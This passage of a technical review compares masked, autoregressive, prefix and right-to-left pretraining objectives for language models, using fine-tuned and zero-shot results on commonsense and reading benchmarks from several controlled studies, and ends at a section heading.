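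The best models have almost no room left to improve on HellaSwag. If 8% of its questions have two right endings and 1% have the wrong answer marked, a model with perfect commonsense would score about 95%, close to the human score. Qwen 2.5 32B already reaches 92% when the answer options are included in the prompt. Small differences between scores above 90% are therefore weak evidence of a difference in commonsense, though the test still separates small models from large ones. WinoGrande leaves the most room for improvement of the three tests, at least for models of Gemma's size.

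Low scores don't guarantee that a test separates strong models. On the Chinese questions in *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), a harder test in the style of HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 scores 67% with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 14 or 32 billion.

### How far people agree on commonsense

All these tests assume that each question has one answer that any sensible person would choose. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) tested this assumption in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, with 2,046 people and 4,407 statements. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. For example, only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up".

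The researchers scored each statement on how widely people agreed on it and how well people predicted the majority view. Scores from two random halves of the participants had a correlation of only 0.60, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of statements, which include many opinions and proverbs. People agreed more on facts and on the physical world, so the problem should be smaller for PIQA than for tests about social life. But Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of commonsense benchmarks in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers.

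They then asked 35 language models the same two questions and measured how often each model agreed with the human majority and predicted it correctly. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, scored 80.4%, almost level with the best GPT-4 version at 80.6%. It is based on T5, which Google pretrained to fill in masked stretches of text. Google later trained Flan-T5 to follow instructions, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of masking. But the score shows that a model can nearly match GPT-4 on this measure without starting from left-to-right pretraining.

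## Controlled experiments judged after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning avoids most of the scoring problems of zero-shot tests. Autoregressive and masked models get the same kind of output layer and learn from the same labelled examples, so there is no need to compare a log-likelihood with a pseudo-log-likelihood. Several teams have combined fine-tuning with controlled pretraining, in which models with different objectives learn from identical text. Their results are better evidence about the effect of the objective than comparisons of released models, but most of their tests measure reading or classification.

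### What the tests measure

| Test | Task | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | classification |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence answers a question | classification |
| MRPC, QQP | Decide whether two sentences or questions mean the same | classification |
| SST-2 | Decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive | classification |
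| SQuAD | Mark the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage; version 2.0 adds questions without an answer | reading |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice exam questions about a passage | reading, some inference |
| ReCoRD | Fill a blank in a statement with a name from a passage | reading and commonsense |
| WNLI | Work out what a pronoun in a Winograd sentence refers to | commonsense |

Everyday knowledge helps a little on most of these tests. For example, recognizing that "the man is asleep" contradicts "the man is dancing" requires some knowledge of sleep. But only ReCoRD and WNLI are meant to test such knowledge. SWAG, CommonsenseQA or WinoGrande would have been more informative, but none of the teams fine-tuned matched models on them.

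### BERT's left-to-right ablation

An ablation removes one feature of a system to see what difference it makes. In 2018, Devlin and colleagues used one to test BERT's bidirectional context. They pretrained a left-to-right model on the same text as BERT, with the same size and settings as BERT base, and compared it with a masked model. Neither model used next-sentence prediction, so they differed only in the objective and its attention mask. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

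| Test | Labelled examples | Masked | Left to right | Left to right with added two-way layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,000 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| MRPC | 3,500 | 86.5 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| SQuAD | about 100,000 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 84.9 |

The masked model scores higher than the left-to-right model on all five tests, but by less than two points on three of them. Leaving out next-sentence prediction made the comparison fairer. The full BERT base, which was trained with it, scores 88.4 on QNLI, 4.1 points above the left-to-right model, but 3.5 of those points come from next-sentence prediction.

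The ten-point gap on SQuAD has the same cause as the problem in the Thom Yorke example. The output layer picks the answer from word vectors that contain no information about later words. Devlin and colleagues kept the left-to-right attention mask during fine-tuning because removing it at that stage made the results worse.

Adding a BiLSTM, a small recurrent network that reads in both directions, to the left-to-right model raised its SQuAD score from 77.8 to 84.9 and closed 70% of the gap. The BiLSTM started from random weights and was trained only during fine-tuning, so the model learned to combine left and right context from the labelled examples, not from pretraining. A good fine-tuned score is therefore weak evidence that a skill comes from pretraining.

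The other tests fit this explanation. The gap is small on the three classification tests with many labelled examples and large on MRPC, which has only 3,500. Fine-tuning on many examples can apparently make up for much of what pretraining left out, although four tests are too few to be sure.

Fine-tuning on SWAG's training questions raised the scores of GPT and BERT large on this commonsense test by about 18 points. Devlin and colleagues report 78.0% for GPT and 86.3% for BERT large after fine-tuning, compared with 60.3% and 68.3% without it in CATs. BERT large passed the 85.0% that a human expert scored on a sample of 100 questions. It is unclear whether the labelled examples taught the models everyday knowledge or how to recognise the style of the language model that wrote the wrong endings. The gap between the two models stayed at about eight points, but it is weak evidence about the pretraining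 objective because BERT large is bigger and was trained on more text.

### XLNet and BERT on the same text

Yang and colleagues trained a large XLNet on only the books and Wikipedia text that BERT had used, with BERT's training settings. For each test, they compared it with the best of three BERT variants, which favours BERT. XLNet scored higher on all 11 tests. Its lead was 2.3 points on both RACE and SQuAD 2.0, 1.1 on MNLI and 0.4 on SST-2. The largest lead, 7.2 points, was on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples.

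These models differ in more than the objective. XLNet's network is based on Transformer-XL, a transformer that encodes the distance between positions and keeps a memory of the preceding stretch of text. To separate the effects of the objective and the network, Yang and colleagues also trained a base-size Transformer-XL network with BERT's masked objective. The figures are medians of five runs, except for BERT's RACE score, which comes from another team.

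| Objective | Network | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked (BERT base) | standard transformer | 64.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| Masked | Transformer-XL | 65.0 | 79.6 | 84.9 | 92.6 |
| Permutation (XLNet base) | Transformer-XL | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 92.7 |

Changing the network accounts for about two-thirds of XLNet's five-point lead on SQuAD 2.0. Changing the objective on the same network adds 1.8 points there and 1.0 on both RACE and MNLI, but makes almost no difference on SST-2.

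Even the comparison between masked and permutation objectives may involve another change, because XLNet predicts runs of neighbouring tokens. When Yang and colleagues removed this feature from a closely related XLNet, its scores fell by 0.7 points on RACE, 0.4 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.1 on MNLI. Minor settings matter about as much, since predicting one-sixth of the tokens instead of one-seventh raised scores by 0.6 points on RACE and 0.7 on SST-2.

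The masked baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". Their retuned masked model, with the same size and the same books and Wikipedia training text, reached 65.6 on RACE and 79.7 on SQuAD 2.0 using a standard transformer. Better tuning raised scores at least as much as the Transformer-XL network did. It more than halved the one-point RACE gap attributed to the objective in the ablation, but barely reduced the gap on SQuAD 2.0, where XLNet remained 1.6 points ahead. Some of that lead could come from XLNet's network.

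Yang and colleagues later compared the full XLNet large with RoBERTa large. They used RoBERTa's training settings but kept their own training text, so the data no longer matched exactly.

| Test | RoBERTa large | XLNet large |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 83.2 | 85.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| MRPC | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 85.9 |

XLNet's lead on RTE has disappeared, which suggests that BERT's poor score on that test was due to its training, not to masking. XLNet's lead on RACE has hardly changed. Yang and colleagues note that XLNet tends to gain most on tasks with long texts, possibly because of its Transformer-XL network.

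On WNLI, a commonsense test, XLNet scored 92.5% and RoBERTa 89.0%. The difference is about five of the test's 146 sentences, and both scores come from combinations of several models, so they are very weak evidence about the effect of the permutation objective.

### Masked and autoregressive models up to a billion parameters

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. An encoder is a model with bidirectional attention that turns text into vectors for uses such as classification and search. The researchers trained every model on the same educational web pages in the same order, up to 100 billion tokens. They then did over 15,000 fine-tuning runs on 12 datasets, using six learning rates and five random seeds for each model on each dataset.

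The table shows average scores for models trained with a single objective. The first number in each pair is for the masked objective with 40% of tokens hidden, and the second is for the autoregressive objective.

| Type of task | 210M | 610M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
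| Question answering | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
| Document search | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

Masked training is clearly better for question answering and sentence classification, and its advantage there grows with model size. The two objectives are about equal for labelling names. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name depends less on the wider context than the other tasks do.

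Some of the larger gaps probably reflect the fine-tuning procedure. All models used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, but the autoregressive models had not used it in pretraining and had at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each to adapt. On MNLI, the autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters scored 71.9, below the 610-million-parameter model's 75.5 and 12.5 points below its masked counterpart.

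The gap is much smaller in a second set of matched models. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ettin, which has pairs of models at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has a masked encoder and an autoregressive decoder with the same network shape and training text. The smaller pairs were trained on about 2 trillion tokens and the largest on a third of that.

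| Ettin model | MNLI, masked | MNLI, autoregressive | Search, masked | Search, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 |

The masked model scores higher in every comparison, and on MNLI it beats an autoregressive model of the next size up. But at 1 billion parameters, the MNLI gap is only 1.9 points, close to the 1.8 in BERT's ablation. Weller and colleagues tried one to four passes through the full MNLI training set, whereas Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues stopped after less than a tenth of it. The Ettin models also had far more pretraining, so fine-tuning length may not be the only reason for the difference. Weller and colleagues also tested the pairs on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, but without fine-tuning.

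### How quickly the two objectives learn

Autoregressive models were ahead early in the training runs of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. After 5,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter autoregressive model led the masked model by 78.6 to 72.5 on sentence classification and by 65.2 to 54.5 on document search. The masked model overtook it on classification by step 10,000 and on search by step 20,000. At that point the masked model also led on question answering, by 48.4 to 40.8. The autoregressive model stayed ahead on labelling names throughout training.

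The autoregressive model probably led early mostly because it made more predictions per step, since the masked model predicted only 40% of the tokens. Each step covered about 2.4 million tokens, so an autoregressive model made 4.7 billion predictions in 2,000 steps, and a masked model needed 5,000 steps to make as many. Their scores at those two points are much closer.

| Type of task | Autoregressive, 2,000 steps | Masked, 5,000 steps |
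|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Labelling names in a text | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Question answering | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Document search | 47.8 | 54.5 |

After the same number of training predictions, the objectives perform about equally on three types of task, and the masked model does better on search. But the masked model has by then been trained on two and a half times as much text. The comparison also covers only one point early in training, when the autoregressive model's learning rate had just reached its full value.

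Devlin and colleagues had found that the masked model overtook the left-to-right one on MNLI "almost immediately". The two findings are compatible because ten thousand steps in the newer experiments cover about 24 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what BERT processed in training. A model trained on little text could still benefit from the autoregressive objective's faster start.

Autoregressive pretraining also made fine-tuning less sensitive to the learning rate. If researchers try only one or two learning rates, a masked model could therefore score badly even if it has learned as much as the autoregressive model.

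### Autoregressive training followed by masked training

Models improve faster at first with the autoregressive objective but end up scoring higher with the masked one, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried autoregressive training followed by masked training. They kept the total at 42,000 steps and varied the autoregressive share. The scores are for models with 610 million parameters.

| Autoregressive share | Classification | Labelling names | Question answering | Search |
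|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| About a quarter | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| Half | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| About three-quarters | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| All | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Using the autoregressive objective for about the first quarter of training gave the best result on every type of task. However, the purely masked model in the table hid 40% of the tokens, which was not its best setting. Hiding 20% gave 87.6 on classification, 92.8 on labelling names and 65.0 on question answering. Compared with the best masked model for each type of task, the mixed model leads by 2.8 points on question answering and only about 0.3 on the others. The mixed models in the table all hid 40% as well, so they might also have improved with a different share of hidden tokens.

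The researchers also took finished models and trained them further with masking. After 22,000 additional steps, the model that had started with the autoregressive objective scored 88.4 on classification, compared with 87.5 for the model trained only with masking. It scored slightly lower on question answering, with 66.6 against 67.7.

Weller and colleagues got the opposite result with Ettin. They trained finished autoregressive models on another 50 billion tokens with masking. The 400-million-parameter model's MNLI score fell from 88.2 to 87.6, while the model trained with masking from the start scored 91.3. Its search score rose from 39.9 to 41.4, still below the masked model's 42.2. Weller and colleagues suspect that starting with autoregressive training helps only when training text is limited, as in the 100-billion-token experiments.

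The share of masked training may also matter. The Ettin model was converted with 50 billion tokens, only about 2.5% of the number it had already been trained on. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added 2,000 masked steps to 42,000 autoregressive ones, their converted model was also behind on classification, scoring 85.4 against 87.1. It pulled ahead only after much longer masked training. The Ettin conversion also used a slightly different task, in which the model predicted each masked token from the vector at the previous position.

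A short autoregressive phase can also help a model that has already finished masked pretraining. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted English and French encoders to medical text. They compared two versions with the same text and computing budget. One used the masked objective throughout, while the other switched to the autoregressive objective and then returned to masking for one-tenth as long.

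On eight French tasks, the detour raised the average from 58.9 to 61.6 for a model with 150 million parameters and from 63.0 to 64.2 for one with 350 million. On 11 English tasks, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie say the gains differed because the French model had seen little medical text before, so it had more to learn. The masked version predicted only 30% of the tokens during the main phase, so the detour also gave the model more than three times as many predictions from the same text.

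To find out where the benefit arose, they kept some of the smaller French model's 22 layers fixed during the autoregressive phase. Fixing the lowest eight reduced the average to 59.3, statistically indistinguishable from masked training alone. Fixing seven middle layers left it at 61.2. The changes in the lower layers also persisted after the model returned to masked training, even when that training lasted as long as the autoregressive phase. The order of objectives can therefore have a lasting effect on a network, at least in models of this size. But the tasks were medical classification and labelling, so the gains are not direct evidence about everyday knowledge.

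### ReCoRD and commonsense

ReCoRD is the only commonsense test in these data-matched comparisons, and its results look extreme. In the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the masked model with 610 million parameters scored 39.9 and the autoregressive one 0.4. At 1 billion parameters, the scores were 56.0 and 4.9.

The autoregressive model's score of 0.4 is probably not due to a lack of knowledge. Picking names from the passage at random would very probably score higher, so the model must have failed at the format of the task. It could find answers in a passage, since it scored 69.4 on SQuAD, but it first had to fill blanks using the words on both sides during a short fine-tuning run. Masked models practise this in pretraining.

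The results after further masked training support this explanation.

| Additional masked steps | ReCoRD, autoregressive at first | ReCoRD, masked throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 39.9 |
| 2,000 | 10.9 | 41.7 |
| 12,000 | 46.8 | 48.7 |
| 22,000 | 52.1 | 51.2 |

The final difference is within the margin of error. A new model trained with the masked objective for 22,000 steps scored only 19.3, so those steps alone do not explain the autoregressive model's score. Autoregressive pretraining therefore added about 33 points on ReCoRD, although this gain did not appear with fine-tuning alone. The gain reflects general reading ability as well as commonsense, and the test cannot separate the two.

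## Controlled experiments judged without fine-tuning

Masked models usually beat autoregressive ones after fine-tuning, but autoregressive models mostly do better in zero-shot tests, even when both were trained on the same text. Both kinds of test use the same pretrained networks, so if one objective simply taught models more about the world, models trained with it should do better on both.

### Separating bidirectional context from bidirectional attention

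BERT has both bidirectional context and bidirectional attention, while GPT has neither. In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) separated the two properties by moving hidden tokens to the end of the text and labelling each with its original position.

When "dog" is hidden in "my dog is hairy", the network receives "my", "is", "hairy" and then a blank labelled as position 2. Attention runs only left to right, so the vector for "my" contains nothing about "hairy". But the blank comes last, so the model can still use the words on both sides of "dog" to predict it.

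A prefix language model has the opposite combination. The tokens before a random split point attend to each other freely, and the model predicts only the tokens after it, from left to right. One rule covers all these cases: position $i$ can draw on position $j$ only if

$$j \le \max(i, b),$$

where $b$ is the number of tokens at the start with bidirectional attention. Setting $b$ to 0 gives GPT's mask, and setting it to the length of the text gives BERT's.

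Artetxe and colleagues trained 24 models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of books, news, stories and web pages. They trained all six variants only at the two smallest sizes. The table shows the results for the models with 355 million parameters.

| Tokens predicted | Bidirectional attention | Perplexity | Commonsense | Filling a blank | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
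| Next (GPT-style) | none | 17.5 | 57.7 | 73.1 | 85.8 |
| Next, after a prefix | prefix | 18.1 | 57.1 | 72.8 | 86.2 |
| Hidden | none | – | – | 73.4 | 85.2 |
| Hidden (BERT-style) | whole text | – | – | 75.0 | 88.0 |
| Hidden and next | none | 18.2 | 56.7 | 72.8 | 85.9 |
| Hidden and next, after a prefix | prefix | 18.8 | 55.8 | 73.4 | 86.7 |

Lower perplexity means better next-token prediction. The commonsense column gives the average score on six zero-shot tests. The blank-filling column shows how often a model picked the right word from 32 candidates, using the scoring method that worked best for that model. The last column gives the average score on six classification tasks.

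Bidirectional attention helps most in fine-tuning. The BERT-style model scores 2.2 points higher than the GPT-style one, but the model that predicts hidden tokens without bidirectional attention scores slightly lower than the GPT-style one. Giving the GPT-style model bidirectional attention only during fine-tuning lowered its score from 85.8 to 77.1. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' autoregressive models also had to be switched to bidirectional attention for fine-tuning.

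The blank-filling results confirm the theory that a left-to-right model can infer an earlier word from later ones. The GPT-style model scored the whole text with each candidate in the blank. At 6.7 billion parameters, it chose correctly 78.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the BERT-style model.

### Zero-shot commonsense scores

The largest models answered these percentages of questions correctly on the six commonsense tests. In StoryCloze, a model must choose the right ending to a short story, and OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions.

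| Test | GPT-style | Hidden and next | Hidden and next, after a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 85.2 | 84.2 | 83.9 |
| HellaSwag | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 75.5 | 73.9 |
| WinoGrande | 60.0 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| StoryCloze | 77.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 51.6 | 49.0 | 50.8 |
| Average | 69.0 | 67.8 | 67.2 |

The GPT-style model has the best average at every size, tied with the prefix model at 125 million parameters. The variants' averages differ by at most three points at any given size, whereas going from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters adds almost 17 points.

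Artetxe and colleagues conclude that bidirectional attention harms zero-shot performance, but part of the harm may come from training on fewer next-token predictions. Judging by the training settings, the model in the last column predicted the next token at only a little over 40% of positions. They also switched off its bidirectional attention for these tests. This probably hurt its results only slightly, since switching it on lowered perplexity on the final fifth of each text from 11.35 to just 11.24.

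The BERT-style model was not evaluated on the commonsense tests because the scoring method was autoregressive. The closest comparison is a zero-shot version of MNLI, where the answer is a single word in the middle of the prompt. The GPT-style model scored 1.3 to 3.2 points higher than the BERT-style one at four sizes and 0.5 points lower at the fifth. Even on a blank-filling task, the masked objective gave no clear advantage without fine-tuning.

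### Six combinations of architecture and objective

A larger experiment included masked models in both kinds of comparison. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, combined three architectures with different objectives:

- A causal decoder has GPT's left-to-right attention.
- A non-causal decoder is the same network with bidirectional attention over the input, such as a question, but not over the output.
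- An encoder-decoder has one stack of layers that reads the input in both directions and another that writes the output from left to right.

The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, but both required about the same amount of computation. Every model processed 168 billion tokens of web text. The masked objective hid stretches of about three tokens and had the model write them out after the rest of the text.

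The researchers tested the models before and after multitask fine-tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as ordinary prompts. This training used 13 billion tokens and mostly different tasks from those in the tests. Testing the models after it therefore falls between a pure zero-shot test and fine-tuning on the test task itself.

| Architecture and objective | Tokens predicted | Set A before, halfway through pretraining | Set A after | Set B after |
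|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, autoregressive | 100% | 42.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Causal decoder, masked | 18% | 37.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder, prefix | 50% | 42.2 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder, masked | 18% | 37.7 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, prefix | 50% | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, masked | 18% | 34.6 | 51.3 | 60.6 |

Set A has about 30 varied tests whose prompts suit GPT-style models, and guessing would score 33. Set B has 11 tests with more natural prompts, and guessing would score 42. Both include HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but set A also covers subjects such as medicine and mathematics, so these averages measure more than commonsense.

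Before multitask fine-tuning, the masked models perform close to chance, so Wang, Roberts and colleagues left them out of the zero-shot comparison at the end of pretraining. In that comparison, the autoregressive causal decoder scored 44.2, the non-causal decoder with the prefix objective scored 43.5, and the encoder-decoder with the same objective scored 39.9. After multitask fine-tuning, the masked encoder-decoder has the highest score on both evaluation sets.

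A few billion tokens of prompted tasks can hardly have supplied most of the knowledge behind such a large gain. The masked models had probably learned much of it in pretraining but could not apply it to a prompt, since they had been trained only to fill gaps. The same models' results halfway through pretraining support this. The masked non-causal decoder trailed the autoregressive causal decoder by 4.7 points on set A before multitask fine-tuning, but both scored 49.0 afterwards.

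### Does predicting fewer tokens mean learning less?

A common explanation for the success of autoregressive models is that they learn from every token they process. Yi Tay, formerly of Google Brain, calls this "loss exposure" in the essay *What happened to BERT & T5?* and considers its lack a big drawback of masked objectives. In the experiments of Wang, Roberts and colleagues, the masked models made about 30 billion predictions, compared with 168 billion for the autoregressive causal decoder.

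The results after multitask fine-tuning suggest that knowledge does not depend mainly on the number of predictions made in pretraining. Fine-tuning put the masked non-causal decoder ahead of the autoregressive causal decoder by 0.6 points on set A and 3.8 on set B. The masked model also beat the non-causal decoder with the prefix objective, which had made almost three times as many predictions. An encoder-decoder with only 42 billion tokens of masked pretraining, or about 8 billion predictions, scored 53.7 on set B, more than the fully trained autoregressive model, but was five points behind it on set A.

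The number of predictions does not explain the zero-shot results either. The two models trained with the prefix objective made the same number of predictions, yet the non-causal decoder scored 3.6 points higher than the encoder-decoder.

The effect of the objective depends on the architecture. With left-to-right attention, the autoregressive objective scored higher than the masked one even after multitask fine-tuning, by 3.3 points on set A and 1.1 on set B. With bidirectional attention over the input, the masked objective scored higher than the prefix objective on both sets. Masked prediction may therefore teach a network more than next-token prediction if the network can combine the text on both sides.

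Changing the objective late in training also helped. Wang, Roberts and colleagues gave the autoregressive model another 51 billion tokens of pretraining, followed by multitask fine-tuning. The model scored 54.9 on set B when the additional pretraining used a masked objective with bidirectional attention, and about 52 when it used the autoregressive objective.

### Models that read from right to left

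An autoregressive model can also be trained backward, to predict each token from those after it. By the chain rule, a backward model can represent the same distribution over texts as a forward one. It also makes just as many predictions, so loss exposure doesn't confound a comparison between the two.

In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained two pairs of models at Apple, one pair with 2 billion parameters per model and the other with 8 billion. Each pair had a left-to-right model and a right-to-left model, trained on the same 350 billion tokens in opposite orders. The table shows the percentage of questions that each 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

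| Test | Content | Left to right | Right to left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 25.0 | 31.7 | +6.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday concepts | 39.2 | 45.0 | +5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 45.0 | 48.4 | +3.4 |
| LogiQA | logic | 30.0 | 31.0 | +1.1 |
| Social IQa | social situations | 44.6 | 43.5 | −1.1 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 38.9 | 37.1 | −1.8 |
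| MathQA | mathematics | 28.8 | 25.3 | −3.4 |
| WinoGrande | ambiguous references | 65.8 | 54.7 | −11.1 |
| ARC | school science | 68.3 | 56.2 | −12.1 |
| PIQA | practical goals | 77.8 | 59.1 | −18.7 |
| HellaSwag | what happens next | 71.6 | 49.2 | −22.4 |

The right-to-left model beats the left-to-right model on four tests and loses on seven. Right-to-left models also did better on the same four tests in two pairs of smaller models. Among the commonsense tests, the right-to-left model does better on CommonsenseQA but much worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. The scoring explains this split better than a difference in knowledge does, since it would be odd for a model to learn more about everyday concepts but far less about everyday events from the same text.

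### One question scored in both directions

The left-to-right model scores each answer by its average log-probability given the question. The right-to-left model reads the answer first, so Zhang and colleagues had it score the question given each answer. They illustrate the difference with the question "Who barks?" and the options "dog" and "cat". In their example, the only possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "puppy", with these made-up probabilities:

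| | dog | puppy | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, given the question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Question, given the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Answer, without the question | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Forward scoring picks "cat" because "dog" shares its probability with "puppy". Backward scoring picks "dog" because the question is more likely after "dog" (0.9) than after "cat" (0.4).

The forward and backward probabilities do not actually disagree. Multiplying the last two rows gives 0.18 for "dog", 0.18 for "puppy" and 0.24 for "cat". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives the first row. The backward score picks a different answer only because it leaves out how common each answer is. With $q$ for the question and $a$ for the answer, Bayes' rule says

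$$\log p(q \mid a) = \log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a) + \log p(q).$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so ranking answers by the backward score gives the same order as the adjustment for wording that Holtzman and colleagues proposed for left-to-right models. In the example, the adjusted forward scores are 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "dog" and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for "cat", so a left-to-right model can pick "dog" too.

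This adjustment alone produces much the same pattern in a left-to-right model. It raised GPT-3's score by 9.3 points on CommonsenseQA and lowered it by 23.7 on HellaSwag, compared with using the average. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models differ in the same directions, by 5.8 and 22.4 points. They used the average for the left-to-right model, so their comparison changes both the reading direction and the scoring rule.

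The right-to-left model's advantage also depends on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues tried adding the probability of the answer back in and dividing by length. The 2-billion-parameter right-to-left model then fell behind the left-to-right model on OpenBookQA (37.0 against 42.4) and CommonsenseQA (41.9 against 42.9), and tied with it on TruthfulQA. It kept its lead on LogiQA. On PIQA its score rose from 57.1 to 70.8, not far below the left-to-right model's 74.5.

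### Three explanations for the preferred direction

Zhang and colleagues call the scoring effect calibration and consider two further explanations. One is computability, or how hard the prediction is to compute. For example, multiplying two prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. The other is conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the text to be predicted. If a question has one natural answer, entropy is low when predicting the answer from the question, but it may be higher in reverse because many questions can lead to that answer.

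To distinguish between these explanations, they trained 2-billion-parameter models only on multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. All equations had the same format and length, which removed calibration effects. The models were tested on picking the right equation from four options.

For equations written as $m \times n = p$, the left-to-right model predicted the product and got 99.8% right. The right-to-left model had to predict both factors from the product, where several pairs may fit, and got 59.7% right. Giving it one factor left only one possible answer but raised its accuracy to just 60.9%. Most of its difficulty therefore came from the calculation rather than from having several possible answers.

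On equations written as $p = m \times n$, the right-to-left model got every answer right. The left-to-right model got 97.8%, or 99.9% when it had to predict only one factor. Uncertainty accounts for most of this small gap.

On the real tests, the direction with lower entropy usually did better. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two of the four tests on which the right-to-left model won. The entropy estimates are rough because they rest on one ten-token continuation per question. Calibration fits the commonsense results best, though Zhang and colleagues point out it cannot explain every difference.

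Reading backwards is somewhat harder to learn overall. The right-to-left models' training loss was 2.1 to 2.4% higher than that of their counterparts.

### Mixing the two objectives

In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) trained each network on both the autoregressive and the masked objective. They changed the masked objective so that each hidden token is predicted from the vector at the previous position, as in the autoregressive objective. Switching objectives therefore changes only the input and the attention mask. The resulting model, GPT-BERT, can run in either mode.

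It was built for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on no more than 100 million words. One of the challenge's tests, EWoK, measures world knowledge such as spatial relations and how objects move. Each item has two contexts and two statements, and the model has to match each statement to its context, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | EWoK, 10 million words | EWoK, 100 million words |
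|---|---|---|
| Masked baseline | 48.9 | 51.9 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| ELC-BERT (masked, previous winner) | 51.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-BERT | 54.6 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT scores higher than the baselines in the table, but the difference can't be attributed to mixing objectives alone. The baselines had a smaller training budget, and GPT-BERT's training text included educational web pages and artificially generated textbooks that its developers chose partly for their factual content. Using only the standard BabyLM text lowered the smaller GPT-BERT's score by 2.0 points. When Charpentier and Samuel varied only the mix of objectives, EWoK scores stayed roughly between 53% and 56%. This range is hard to interpret because removing minor features of the network or the training schedule also shifted scores by almost a point in either direction.

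The mix of objectives mattered more for grammar. On BLiMP, the purely autoregressive model scored 76.6% and the purely masked model 84.3%, each tested in the mode it was trained in. A model trained with a 1:7 ratio of autoregressive to masked training reached 84.8%. Mixed training also improved the score in autoregressive mode, to 79.2% with equal shares of both objectives.

*Dual-objective Language Models*, by the same researchers, extends the idea to 470-million-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens, with masked diffusion as the masked objective. Its nine zero-shot tests include CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. When training text was plentiful, devoting 1/16 of training to masked diffusion barely changed left-to-right scores but greatly improved bidirectional scores, as did a share as small as 1/256.

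More surprisingly, these mostly autoregressive models beat purely masked diffusion models at bidirectional scoring. Most of what a model learns from left-to-right prediction must therefore be usable for bidirectional scoring after a little training in that mode. This is evidence against the view that each objective teaches a separate body of knowledge.

### Autoregressive and diffusion models trained on the same text

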